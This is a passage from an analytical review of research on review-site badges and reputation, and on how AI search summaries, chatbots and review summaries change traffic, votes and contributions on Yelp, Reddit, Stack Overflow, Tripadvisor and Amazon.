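Suppose, for example, that each reviewer's rating equals the restaurant's true quality plus a random error, and that the error has half the variance for Elite members that it has for everyone else. The most accurate average then counts each Elite rating twice. If two Elite members give a restaurant 3 stars and four other people give it an average of 4.5, the ordinary average is (2 × 3 + 4 × 4.5) ÷ 6 = 4.0, and the weighted average is (4 × 3 + 4 × 4.5) ÷ 8 = 3.75. A quarter-star difference can change the rating Yelp displays,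 and Luca's results suggest that such a change would affect an independent restaurant's revenue.

The usefulness of these weights depends on how well Yelp selects Elite members. If Yelp began to choose them mainly for writing a lot, their ratings might become no more accurate than anyone else's, and counting those ratings twice would make the average worse.

### Badges and reviews that seem to come from a machine

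Since the release of ChatGPT, readers have had another reason to look for a badge, because they may suspect that a language model wrote a review and that nobody visited the restaurant. Knight and colleagues collected 79,233 Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants from between January 2022 and August 2023. They used ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, to flag reviews that a language model had probably written, and examined how votes for the same reviewers changed after ChatGPT appeared.

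Reviewers without an Elite badge received 0.17 standard deviations fewer "useful" votes when their detected use of AI rose by one standard deviation. For Elite reviewers, the estimated change was almost exactly zero, possibly because the badge reassures readers that a real customer wrote the review.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. When Knight and colleagues compared individual reviews without following the same reviewers over time, AI-flagged reviews got fewer votes for both Elite and non-Elite members, and the gap was slightly larger for Elite members. The AI detector is also unreliable. It flagged about 1.5% of Yelp reviews before ChatGPT existed and 2.3% in July 2023, so more than half of the later flags may have been false alarms. Elite members may simply use AI more carefully than other reviewers. On Amazon, the corresponding estimates for reviewers with and without Vine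 Voice badges were too imprecise to show whether the groups differed.

Knight and colleagues also ran experiments in which they showed 292 people Yelp reviews, some original and some rewritten by ChatGPT, and told them that either a customer or ChatGPT was the author. Readers gave lower ratings because they believed a machine was the author, not because of anything in the text. They rated a customer's review about 1.5 points less useful on a seven-point scale when they believed ChatGPT had written it. They found ChatGPT's version about as useful as the original when they believed a customer had written it.

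In another experiment, with 587 people, the penalty for a ChatGPT label was about 0.8 points. It disappeared when readers also learned that the review came from a verified visit. The main analysis left out people who didn't believe this assurance, which makes it look more effective than it would be on a real site. No one in these experiments saw an Elite badge. It seems likely that a badge can calm such suspicions, but only for readers who know that Yelp vets its Elite members and trust the vetting.

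A badge doesn't seem to protect reviewers when their writing gets worse. In April 2023, Yelp began showing people the words "Food", "Service" and "Ambiance" while they wrote a restaurant review, and each word turned green once the review covered that topic. *AI in the Pen* (Wang, Liang and Wei, 2025) compared about 1.56 million reviews from 2022 and 2023 in seven American cities. After the change, reviews were 4.8% longer, but there were 2.5% fewer of them and they received 3.7% fewer helpful votes.

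| | People who had never been Elite | Current and former Elite members |
|---|---|---|
| Length of reviews | +4.6% | +2.8% |
| Number of reviews | −2.2% | −0.8% |
| Votes for helpfulness | −2.3% | −7.2% |

Elite members changed their habits less than other reviewers but lost about three times as large a share of their votes. Wang and colleagues suggest that Elite reviews were already long, that adding topics made them harder to read, and that readers expect more of them. Timing may also explain some of the loss, because the researchers began collecting data in March 2024, when reviews from late 2023 had had only a few months to attract votes. They tried to remove differences in trends between the two years, but reviewers who normally collect votes over a long period would still look worse.

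### When readers no longer see the badge

A company can keep awarding badges after readers have stopped seeing them, but the badges may then be worth less to the people who get them. The threshold model allows for this, because Anderson and colleagues assume a value for each badge without explaining where it comes from. In the simplified version above, a user who is one vote short of a badge worth 10 units spends 24% of their actions on voting. That share falls to 18% if the badge is worth 5 units, and to the usual 10% if it is worth nothing.

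How much value a badge loses depends on why people want it. Huttenlocher's slides for *Steering User Behavior With Badges* (2013) list five possible reasons, taken from earlier work by Judd Antin and Elizabeth Churchill: a badge can give people a goal, teach them what the site is for, build their reputation, confer status and mark them as members of a group. A badge can do the first two without anyone else seeing it, but other people have to see it for it to build reputation or confer status.

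The Wikipedia experiments suggest that an award can work even if the people who see it are mostly other contributors. Readers who look up an article rarely know who wrote it, let alone which of its editors has a barnstar. *Fostering Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* (2015), an earlier version of Gallus's study, argues that the award affected how recipients saw themselves as well as how others saw them. But the newcomers knew that their award was public, so the experiment can't show whether a private one would have worked.

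Yelp's Elite Squad has an audience of this kind, because its members meet at parties and know who else belongs. Members who value the company and the free food could stay keen for years after customers stopped noticing the badge, but those who joined so that strangers would take their advice would have much less reason to stay.

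## How much less people read when an AI summary answers

AI summaries can take votes and readers away from contributors only if the people who read the summaries would otherwise have opened the original posts. The best evidence comes from Google searches, because researchers can record whether someone who sees a summary also clicks on a website.

### Google with and without AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment with 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer. In January 2026 they installed an extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. For 374 participants, chosen at random, the extension also removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Afterwards, more than 95% of these two groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

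The extension detected when Google had produced an overview, even if the extension then hid it, so the researchers could compare similar searches with and without one.

| Clicks to other websites per search | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| – at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| – further down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Google produced no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |
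| All searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Overviews reduced clicks by 38% on the searches where they appeared, or by 39.8% in a later version of the analysis. Google produced overviews for only about 42% of searches, so the reduction across all searches was 19%. People who saw overviews didn't search more often, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks.

The whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page, and the highest-ranked results lost the most clicks. But Google doesn't choose the position at random, so overviews further down may appear for searches where people want to visit a website anyway.

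Google has argued that the remaining visits are of higher quality, but Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long people stayed on the sites they reached or how often they left immediately. If overviews had mainly removed pointless visits, the remaining visitors should have stayed longer, so the lost visits were probably much like the ones that remained. Links inside the overviews replaced few of the lost visits, since they accounted for only about 8% of all clicks.

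The extension sent the remaining 295 participants to AI Mode whenever they searched. They clicked on 0.36 websites per search, although the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search. This comparison is less reliable because many people in this group uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, and those who stayed may have been unusually fond of AI.

An earlier Pew Research Center study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern in the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether after seeing an overview (26%, compared with 16% without one).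 The gap remained when the researchers accounted for the length and form of the query, but Google may still show overviews for questions that need less reading.

Many searches ended without a click before AI Overviews existed, because Google's results page often contains enough of an answer. The research firm SparkToro estimates that up to 68% of American searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a website, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. AI accounts for only part of that. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 60% of searches ended without a click when Google worked as usual, and 50% still did when the extension hid the overviews.

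### What Wikipedia lost

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) followed a single large site, Wikipedia, for 13 months, whereas the experiment covers all kinds of websites for two weeks. Google introduced AI Overviews for all American users in May 2024 but began bringing them to the European Union only in early 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. The researchers could therefore use difference-in-differences to compare about half a million English articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions.

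In the German comparison, search engine visits to each English article fell 15.7%, from an average of 4,222 a month before May 2024 to 3,559 from May to December. Visits to the German versions fell 10.8%, from 624.5 to 556.8. English articles therefore got 94.5% of the visits they would have had if their traffic had fallen at the German rate, so AI Overviews would account for a loss of about 5.5%.

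The comparison with French gives 4.8%. The average of the two estimates implies about 100 million fewer visits to the English Wikipedia each month. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) cites an older estimate of about 15% from the researchers who produced these two, but the October 2026 version of their study gives the lower figures.

A fall of 5% is much smaller than 19%, but most readers of the English Wikipedia live outside the United States. If the whole loss had come from American readers, their visits would have fallen by about 13% (5.1 ÷ 0.4). The true American figure is probably lower, because Google extended AI Overviews to Britain, India and other countries in August 2024.

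The size of the loss also depends on the comparison. English articles lost 16.5% when measured against the Japanese edition over a shorter period. The German and French results depend on the assumption that nothing else made the editions drift apart after May 2024. They remain statistically clear only if any such drift was less than about 40% (for German) or 35% (for French) of the largest drift before that date, which is a fairly narrow margin. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

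### People who ask a chatbot instead

Someone who asks ChatGPT may never see Google's results page. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) studied the browsing records of American households on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. Households visited another website after 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. About three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never reached another website from it during those ten months.

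The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because people also use ChatGPT for tasks that wouldn't normally lead them to a website, such as writing letters or solving equations. The more important question for websites is whether people search less once a chatbot can look things up for them.

In February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that had been using ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used only Google's chatbot, Gemini. The first group began to use ChatGPT more, but their use of ordinary search engines did not change detectably. The estimated change was zero, with a margin of error of nearly four searches a week.

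This average combines households that responded differently. Those that had searched relatively little before the change made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a fall of 36%. The estimate for heavier searchers was a small increase that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the two groups search for different things. A chatbot can replace a search for a calculator or a product's specifications more easily than a search that leads to a video or a discussion.

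Visits from ordinary search seemed to fall by about 46% for software tools and 27% for brands' own websites, but these estimates are weak and shrink under another statistical method. Visits to social media, the category that includes Reddit, showed no detectable change.

This is somewhat reassuring for forums, although ChatGPT sends them few visitors. Social media's share of visits from ChatGPT was 15.7 percentage points smaller than its share of visits from Google. If people do start asking ChatGPT the questions that once led them from Google to a forum, the forum will probably lose most of those visits. The data also end in July 2025. By November 2026, OpenAI was reporting that ChatGPT handled a fifth as many searches as Google, so a study of that month might find a larger effect.

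### When the summary is on the review site itself

Fewer people may read a site's reviews even if just as many visit the site. *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com that tested AI summaries of hotel reviews. The summaries made people more likely to book. Users spent less of their attention on detailed reviews and looked at more hotels instead.

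Suppose a traveller used to consider three hotels and read ten reviews of each. With summaries, she considers eight hotels and reads two reviews of each of her three favourites. She may well make a better choice, but she has read 6 reviews instead of 30. Trip.com's own figures for visits and bookings would look excellent, even though reviewers would have lost most of their audience.

The summaries still conveyed the hotels' reputations, but reviewers had fewer chances to build their own. The reviews were still useful to shoppers, though. Wang and colleagues describe summaries and reviews as complementary, and found that summaries raised bookings most when they added something not already obvious from the reviews. Some travellers may use a summary to decide which reviews to open. A reviewer with an unusual observation could then keep more readers than one who repeats that the rooms are clean.

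### Reddit's search traffic in 2026

Reddit's published figures show how much one forum relies on search. In the second quarter of 2026 it had 130.3 million daily users and 514.6 million weekly users, according to eMarketer's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook*. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told shareholders at the time, "People don't want a summary of Reddit; they want Reddit." But according to Scott's *Reddit's Huffman*, he also called the traffic from search engines "choppy", and the number of daily users in the United States fell from 53.5 million to 53.2 million.

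Three months later the worldwide figure was still 130.3 million. Visits from search engines had fallen further and were dropping by more than a million a week in October, according to Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*. Reddit warned that if this continued, its daily users could fall by a "low-double-digit percentage" in the fourth quarter.

Reddit's figures have no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of AI summaries from the effect of changes to Google's rankings. Huffman blames Google's AI features, but he has a commercial interest because Reddit sells Google access to its posts. Still, one would expect a decline in visits from search based on Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

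On 29 October 2026 Huffman announced that Reddit would become "a primarily logged-in experience". For two decades almost anyone could read almost everything on the site without an account. Reddit planned to test the change outside the United States before the end of the year and extend it from 2027, according to *AI Is Forcing Reddit To Get Way Worse* (Gach, 2026). People who follow a search engine link to a post will still be able to read that post, according to *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026). Reddit hadn't decided what else would stay open. Huffman gave several reasons for the change, including better advertising and protection against companies that copy its posts without permission.

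### Visitors who could never vote

Most people who read Reddit on a given day can't affect anyone's karma, because only logged-in users can vote. In the second quarter, 77.7 million of Reddit's 130.3 million daily users were not logged in, according to *Reddit plans to make logins the norm after 20 years* (Rijo, 2026).

How a drop in traffic affects karma therefore depends on who stops visiting. Suppose Reddit loses 12% of its daily users, or 15.6 million people, and the members who leave voted about as often as those who stay.

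| Who stops coming | Logged-out visitors left | Members left | Change in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only logged-out visitors | 62.1 million | 52.6 million | None |
| Both groups in proportion | 68.4 million | 46.3 million | −12% |
| Only members | 77.7 million | 37.0 million | −30% |

The real outcome is probably close to the top row, because members are more likely to open Reddit's app or home page directly, while many logged-out visitors arrive from search engines. But some members also find threads through Google and vote on them, so Reddit will probably lose some votes. Outsiders will find this hard to check, because Reddit planned to stop reporting logged-in and logged-out users separately in the second half of 2026, according to MarketBeat (2026).

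Members also use the site more. Jen Wong, Reddit's chief operating officer, told Fischer that their engagement is about five times that of logged-out users. If this means five times as much activity per person, the 52.6 million members account for about 77% of activity on Reddit, though they are only 40% of its daily users.

Logged-out visitors matter to karma mainly because they might become members. If one in twenty of the 77.7 million signed up and came back daily, Reddit would gain 3.9 million members, an increase of about 7%. The new login screens might cause this, and Reddit could then have more voters but fewer readers. The screens might also drive away people who would have signed up after reading for a few more months. Huffman said Reddit will track how many visitors become members, which should show which effect is larger.

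### From lost clicks to lost votes

When a site gets fewer clicks from search, its votes fall by a smaller percentage, even if every member votes. Imagine a forum with 100,000 visits a day. Of these, 70,000 are by members who come directly and 30,000 come from Google, and 5% of the visits from Google are by logged-in members. If AI Overviews remove 19% of the visits from Google, the forum loses 5,700 visits, or 5.7% of its traffic. But it loses only 285 of its 71,500 visits by members, and so about 0.4% of its votes. If half of the people coming from Google were members, it would lose about 3.4%. In practice, Glenski and colleagues found that many Reddit members rarely vote.

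Clicks also measure reading only roughly. Someone who opens a Reddit thread may read forty comments or leave after the title, and both count as one visit. When an AI overview replaces a visit that would have ended at the title, no commenter loses a reader, so the lost click overstates the drop in reading. On Trip.com, visit counts understate the drop, because people kept visiting the site but read fewer of its reviews.

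The decline in writing on the Chinese Wikipedia suggests that contributors may miss even readers who never voted. But a site that gets fewer visits from search won't necessarily get fewer contributions. Zhang and colleagues found that comments on Reddit rose after AI Overviews spread to more countries.

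## What happened to posts, answers and reviews after AI summaries arrived

Comments on Reddit rose after AI summaries arrived, although a forum that loses clicks might be expected to lose comments too. The rise faded only after Google launched AI Mode. Stack Overflow has lost most of its questions since ChatGPT appeared. One study of review sites found fewer reviews after AI summaries arrived, and another found more.

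### More comments on Reddit

Google lists Reddit's adult communities in its ordinary search results but does not let AI Overviews cite them. General communities can appear in both. Zhang and colleagues used this rule to compare the two groups in a difference-in-differences analysis.

The researchers followed 105,012 public communities from January 2024 to July 2025, each with at least 10 posts in December 2023. They classed a community as adult if more than half of its December 2023 posts were labelled "over 18", which gave 34,329 adult communities and 70,683 general ones. They split the study period at 15 August 2024, when Google extended AI Overviews to six more countries.

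| Daily average per community | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments in general communities | 105.4 | 114.5 | +9.2 |
| Comments in adult communities | 32.3 | 28.8 | −3.4 |
| People commenting in general communities | 53.6 | 60.0 | +6.4 |
| People commenting in adult communities | 13.0 | 12.7 | −0.3 |

The estimated effect is 9.2 + 3.4 = 12.6 more comments a day, or 12.0% of the earlier level in general communities, and 6.7 more commenters a day, or 12.4%. Because the percentages are almost equal, the increase in comments must have come mainly from more people commenting rather than the same people writing more.

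Small communities gained the most in relative terms. Comments rose by about half in communities with up to 2,080 members and by 10% in those with more than 12,385. Zhang and colleagues think AI Overviews point people to small communities they would not otherwise have found. This could help contributors there build a reputation, since anyone who comments can also vote, but the study did not count votes.

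### Replacement and discovery

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two opposing effects to explain how Reddit could gain commenters even though AI Overviews reduce clicks to websites overall. In the replacement effect, the summary answers the question, such as what the capital of France is, and the searcher has no reason to visit the source. In the discovery effect, the summary leads the searcher to a discussion that they want to read in full or join. For example, someone who asks what it is like to live in Paris may see that the summary cites a Reddit thread and open it to read what residents wrote.

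Discovery should therefore matter more in communities that people visit for opinions and experiences than in those they visit for facts. To test this, the researchers had Google's Gemini model sort the communities by whether a reader could get most of the value from the posts alone. Communities about experience gained 17.6 comments a day, compared with 7.7 in communities about facts. The gains in commenters were 9.9 and 3.5, respectively.

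Gemini's instructions put memes and picture galleries in the same category as news and product specifications, so some of the communities "about facts" contain few facts. The gains are also numbers of comments, not percentages. Discussion communities probably had more comments to begin with, so the same percentage increase would give them a larger gain. The difference between the two kinds of community fits the theory, but it may be smaller than it looks.

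### What AI Mode changed

AI Mode lets people ask follow-up questions, so it can supply some of the detail they used to go to Reddit for. Google launched it worldwide on 21 August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues extended their data to that December to see what happened.

| Estimated daily gain per general community | Before AI Mode | After AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, communities about experience | 17.2 | 4.6 |
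| Comments, communities about facts | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| Commenters, communities about experience | 9.8 | 4.4 |
| Commenters, communities about facts | 3.5 | 1.8 |

Communities about experience lost their advantage in comments, and their advantage in commenters shrank by 59%. The last column averages about four months, during which the gains were still shrinking. By November 2025, the overall effect on Reddit was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

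People might also have stopped clicking because they gradually came to trust AI answers more. Zhang and colleagues doubt this, because the gains held steady from April to July 2025 and fell only after AI Mode's worldwide launch. The timing supports their view, but it is a single date, and anything else that hurt general communities more than adult ones that autumn could have produced the same pattern. The age checks that Reddit introduced in Britain in July 2025 probably don't explain the decline, because they should have reduced activity in adult communities, which would have made the estimated gains larger.

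### Whether adult communities are a fair comparison

Google seems to follow its own rule. The researchers manually entered the titles of 500 posts from general communities and 500 from adult ones into Google. It produced an overview for 285 of the general titles and 190 of the adult ones, and none of the overviews cited adult material.

But this check also reveals a weakness in the comparison, because for 38% of the adult titles, an overview appeared that cited only other sources. Adult communities may therefore lose clicks to AI Overviews without being able to gain any from citations, while the communities they are compared with can gain or lose. The decline in adult communities accounts for about 27% of the estimated rise in comments (3.4 of 12.6) but only about 4% of the rise in commenters, so the result for commenters is less exposed to this problem.

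The two kinds of community also have different users. Earlier research cited by Zhang and colleagues found that about 98% of the people who write in adult communities never appear in general ones. An American presidential election and a change of government after August 2024 gave people in general communities more to argue about. The estimated effect peaked in February 2025. Leaving out that month reduces the rise in comments only slightly, to 11.2%, but political arguments weren't limited to that month.

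The two groups moved roughly in parallel before the overviews spread, but only seven months were available for that check. The estimate for comments stays statistically significant only if any later drift between the groups was less than 30% of the largest drift in those months. For the estimate for commenters, the limit is 50%.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) show in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* that Reddit communities can grow at considerably different rates without AI. They compared different kinds of community at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Relative to hobby communities, those for emotional support and relationship advice gained about 11% a year on average, while those for idle curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations, lost about 18%. Zhang and colleagues compared different groups, but a gap of 12% over a year is clearly not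 unusual on Reddit.

AI Overviews probably brought some commenters to Reddit, since the gains were largest where the discovery effect should be strongest and fell when AI Mode arrived. The 12% figure is much less certain.

### New posts

Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect on the number of new posts or the number of people writing them. This is plausible because visitors who follow a link to a thread can reply there without starting a new one. Since the effect on new posts was unclear, the study can't show whether people ask fewer questions on Reddit because they now get answers from Google.

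Ibrahim and Zaki looked for a decline in posts asking for advice after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which would suggest that people were taking their questions to ChatGPT. They compared 26 communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law, tax and computer problems, with 90 communities for hobbies such as knitting and houseplants. Between the winter and spring before the release and the same months a year later, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from a decline of 3.4% to a rise of about 14%.

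An earlier study by Gao and Hahn found a decline of about 8% in 17 advice communities on Reddit. It compared those communities with themselves a year earlier, so any trend already under way could have affected the result.

AI-written posts could hide a decline in human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki ran detection software on 274,411 posts and estimated that by 2024 and 2025 the AI-written share had grown by 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities. Hiding an 8% decline would have required a difference of about 5 points. They found no extra growth in AI-written comments, but the software had trouble recognising comments from some newer models.

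In the longer comparison with 2024 and 2025, advice communities gained 24% relative to hobby communities, or about 13% after an adjustment for earlier drift. AI Overviews can't have caused all of this rise, because much of it came in early 2024, after Google had agreed to license Reddit's posts but before it introduced AI Overviews to all Americans. The gap also narrowed during 2025.

### Stack Overflow's easy questions

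Stack Overflow had been losing contributors for years before ChatGPT. Its users wrote about 110,000 questions and answers a week in 2016, about 60,000 in 2022, and about 40,000 six months after ChatGPT's release. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) compared this decline with activity on four similar sites. Two were for programmers in Russia and China, where OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT, and two were for mathematics, which early versions of ChatGPT did badly. Relative to these sites, Stack Overflow lost 16% of its posts on average, and about 25% by the end of April 2023. The paper was published in 2024 as *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*.

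Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, also found a decline on Stack Overflow, strongest among newer users, but none in Reddit's software developer communities. They suggest that social ties protected Reddit. Programmers who enjoy the company have a reason to stay even if a chatbot can give them working code.

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow continued to fall, from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024, a drop of 76%, according to *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). This figure has no comparison group, so it includes any decline that would have happened without AI.

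Most of the questions that disappeared were easy ones. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026), Han, Kim and colleagues used a language model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Before ChatGPT's release, about 33% were basic and 15% advanced. Three years after it, 6.7% were basic and 53.8% advanced.

These are shares of a shrinking total. Suppose that Stack Overflow used to get 100 such questions, 33 of them basic and 15 advanced, and now gets 25. At the new shares, fewer than 2 of the 25 would be basic and about 13 would be advanced. Nearly all the basic questions would be gone, and most of the advanced ones would remain. (Stack Overflow may well have lost more than three-quarters of its questions by late 2025, in which case advanced questions fell further too.)

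We would expect this if people no longer needed to ask. If they had stopped asking because Stack Overflow had too few readers left to answer, hard questions should have fallen at least as much as easy ones, since fewer people can answer them.

Han and colleagues also argue that easy questions declined mainly on common topics, where language models had plenty of text to learn from. The evidence for this is weaker, because the share of basic questions fell almost as fast on rare topics (0.11 percentage points a week) as on common ones (0.13). Only the decline on common topics was statistically significant, but that may only reflect how few questions there are on rare topics.

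### The experts who left

Fewer easy questions also mean fewer chances for other users to earn points by answering them. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026), Kim, Vitale and colleagues examined the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. People who had mainly written answers began writing fewer almost immediately after the release, but askers accepted a larger share of these answers, about 2 percentage points above the earlier trend.

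Among people who had mainly asked questions, by contrast, the average number of answers rose and the share accepted fell by 2 points. Kim and colleagues' figures suggest that the average rose largely because people who answered only occasionally had stopped. About 7,300 of these users wrote answers in the first year and only about 3,400 in the second, while those who answered in both years wrote almost exactly as many as before. Kim and colleagues instead see the change as a sign that AI helps people who used to ask questions start answering them.

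Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months, according to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026). Less established users tended to leave first, but after generative AI became widely available, high-reputation users' departure rate rose over time and moved closer to that of less established users.

This doesn't contradict the finding that newer users accounted for most of the early decline. Suppose 10% of new users and 2% of experts used to leave each month, and now 11% and 4% do. New users still leave at a higher rate, but the rate for experts has doubled. An expert who has written thousands of answers is also much harder for a forum to replace than a new user.

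Ching attributes these departures to what he calls signal compression. When anyone can produce an answer that looks expert, real experts no longer stand out and have less reason to make the effort. Kim and colleagues' results are some evidence against this, since the gap in accepted answers between habitual answerers and habitual askers widened after ChatGPT. But an asker can run the code before accepting an answer, while other readers may judge by appearance and could find it harder to tell expert answers from those that only look expert.

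The experts may have had other reasons to leave. Some may have enjoyed answering simple questions, and few of those are left. Pang and colleagues note that Stack Overflow's moderators went on strike in 2023 over its policy on AI-written answers. A higher exit rate alone can't show which of these reasons mattered most.

### Fewer hotel reviews, more sweater reviews

Tripadvisor began showing AI summaries above the reviews of some hotels in November 2023. Expedia, another travel site, had no such summaries. *The Effect of Review Summary* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared new reviews of the same 619 American hotels on both sites over the three months before and after the change. If a hotel renovated its rooms or hired better staff, its reviews should improve on both sites, so such changes don't distort the comparison.

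Once the hotels had summaries, the number of reviews they received each month on Tripadvisor fell by 18% relative to Expedia. The reviews were about 4% shorter, although that estimate is only weakly significant, and the average rating rose by 0.06 stars. The share of strongly negative reviews fell by 1.2 percentage points overall and by 2.1 points for hotels with fewer than four stars. Experienced reviewers cut back more than others.

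A hotel's reputation can therefore improve even if its service doesn't. The summaries were very favourable, averaging 0.87 on a tone scale with a maximum of 1. A guest who had a bad night may read one and decide that complaining would make no difference. Nosko and Tadelis found that eBay customers who leave no feedback are often dissatisfied, and summaries may lead more dissatisfied customers to stay silent.

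*Amplifying or Muting?* (Sun and Tong, 2026) found that women's sweaters on Amazon received more reviews after AI summaries appeared, with no significant change in ratings. The increase was larger for sweaters whose existing reviews contained controversial information.

The two results may differ because Amazon sells the sweaters reviewed on its site. In Wang, Tong and Dong's experiment on Trip.com, summaries made people more likely to book, and they may also make people more likely to buy a sweater. For example, if 1,000 people buy a sweater and 5% of them review it, it gets 50 reviews. If a summary raises sales by 20% but lowers the share of buyers who write a review to 4.5%, the sweater gets 54. Tripadvisor's reviewers may have booked their hotel anywhere, so a summary that helps travellers choose brings in fewer extra reviewers.

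The comparison groups could also explain part of the difference. Comparing Tripadvisor with Expedia doesn't account for other changes at Tripadvisor. If Tripadvisor lost visitors that winter or sent fewer reminders to write, its reviews would have declined even without summaries. The Amazon study matched similar sweaters, so site-wide changes should matter less. But when a shopper buys a sweater with a summary instead of one without, a possible reviewer moves from one group to the other, which makes the increase look larger than it is for Amazon as a whole.

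Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in how people respond to summaries. On Tripadvisor, the number of reviews fell by about 22% when the summary drew on many earlier reviews, and by 13% when it drew on few. On Amazon, the increase was largest where the reviews contained something to argue about. Both patterns would make sense if people write less when a summary seems to cover everything and more when they still have something to add.

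AI summaries can also change what reviewers contribute. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied two large Chinese travel platforms in *AI Summaries and Online Review Contributions*. When the platforms began to summarise the text of reviews, a larger share of new reviews included pictures, and reviews without pictures contained more new information. When the summaries covered pictures as well, reviewers moved back towards text, and the pictures they still posted became more original. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reviewers try not to repeat what the summary already contains.

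Cheng and colleagues found the opposite on Tripadvisor, where the topics of later reviews became more similar to those in the summaries, mainly because inexperienced reviewers imitated them. But similarity rose by only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Chinese result is more encouraging for reviewers who want to be noticed, since a photograph of a damp ceiling gives readers visual evidence that a text summary can't.

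### Not needing to ask, or not being read

People may contribute less because they no longer need to ask easy questions. With fewer questions to answer, experts have fewer chances to earn reputation, but they may still get as many votes for each answer. People may also contribute less because fewer others read what they write, in which case each answer earns fewer votes, however good it is.

The decline in basic questions on Stack Overflow is the clearest evidence that people no longer need to ask. The decline in answers is harder to interpret, because experts can't answer questions nobody has posted. Finding out whether experts have become less willing to answer would require data on how many suitable questions each of them saw.

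Reviews offer a cleaner test because nobody writes a hotel review to get an answer, so the fall on Tripadvisor can't come from people no longer needing to ask. More likely, people saw the summary and felt they had nothing to add, or assumed nobody would read further. The fall probably doesn't come from reviewers noticing that they had lost readers, since most people review hotels only occasionally and three months gave them little time to notice fewer helpful votes than usual.

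Votes per contribution would most directly show whether contributors are losing readers who vote. Zhang and colleagues instead counted comments and commenters, and Cheng and colleagues counted reviews. Kim and colleagues wanted to use upvotes, but their data contained only running totals, so they couldn't track changes over time and used accepted answers.

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did measure votes per post. They counted the upvotes and downvotes that each Stack Overflow post received within five weeks and found no significant change after ChatGPT's release. Since the number of posts fell by about a third in those six months, the total number of votes on new posts must have fallen by roughly as much. But people who kept writing received about as many votes per post as before. This suggests that the early decline came from people asking less, and that those who still posted had not yet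 lost their voters.

The researchers take steady votes as a sign that the quality of posts hadn't changed, which assumes that each post still had about as many voters. But steady votes are a sign of a steady audience only if quality hadn't changed. If people took many poor questions to ChatGPT instead and some voters also left, the two effects on votes could have cancelled out. The figures also end in June 2023, almost a year before Google introduced AI Overviews to all Americans, so they show only what happened when a chatbot began to answer programmers' questions.

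## What AI summaries take from votes and reviewers' status

Votes can affect what people read in an AI summary. The software has to choose a few comments out of thousands, and a high score is one sign that a comment is worth choosing. Reddit Answers, Reddit's own AI search, links each quotation to the original comment, so outside researchers can compare the comments it used with the others in the same discussion.

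Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, made this comparison for 20 communities where people ask for advice or support on subjects such as money, health, law and parenting. They used a language model to turn posts from these communities into 10,000 short questions, then asked Reddit Answers each question three times. They then downloaded the discussions behind the 30,000 answers, which contained 14.68 million comments.

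### Which comments get into an answer

| | Comments used in an answer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Median rank by score within the discussion (0 = lowest, 1 = highest) | 0.91 | 0.45 (comments not used) |
| Direct replies to the post | 92% | 53% (all comments) |
| Median time after the post | 1.2 hours | 5.9 hours (comments not used) |
| Score of zero or below | 0.5% | 5.1% (all comments) |

A comment's rank by score predicted its selection better than anything else the researchers measured. When other features such as length and age were equal, a comment ranked one standard deviation higher had 2.88 times the odds of selection. If a discussion's comments are spread evenly over the ranking, a comment nine-tenths of the way up has a little over four times the odds of one in the middle.

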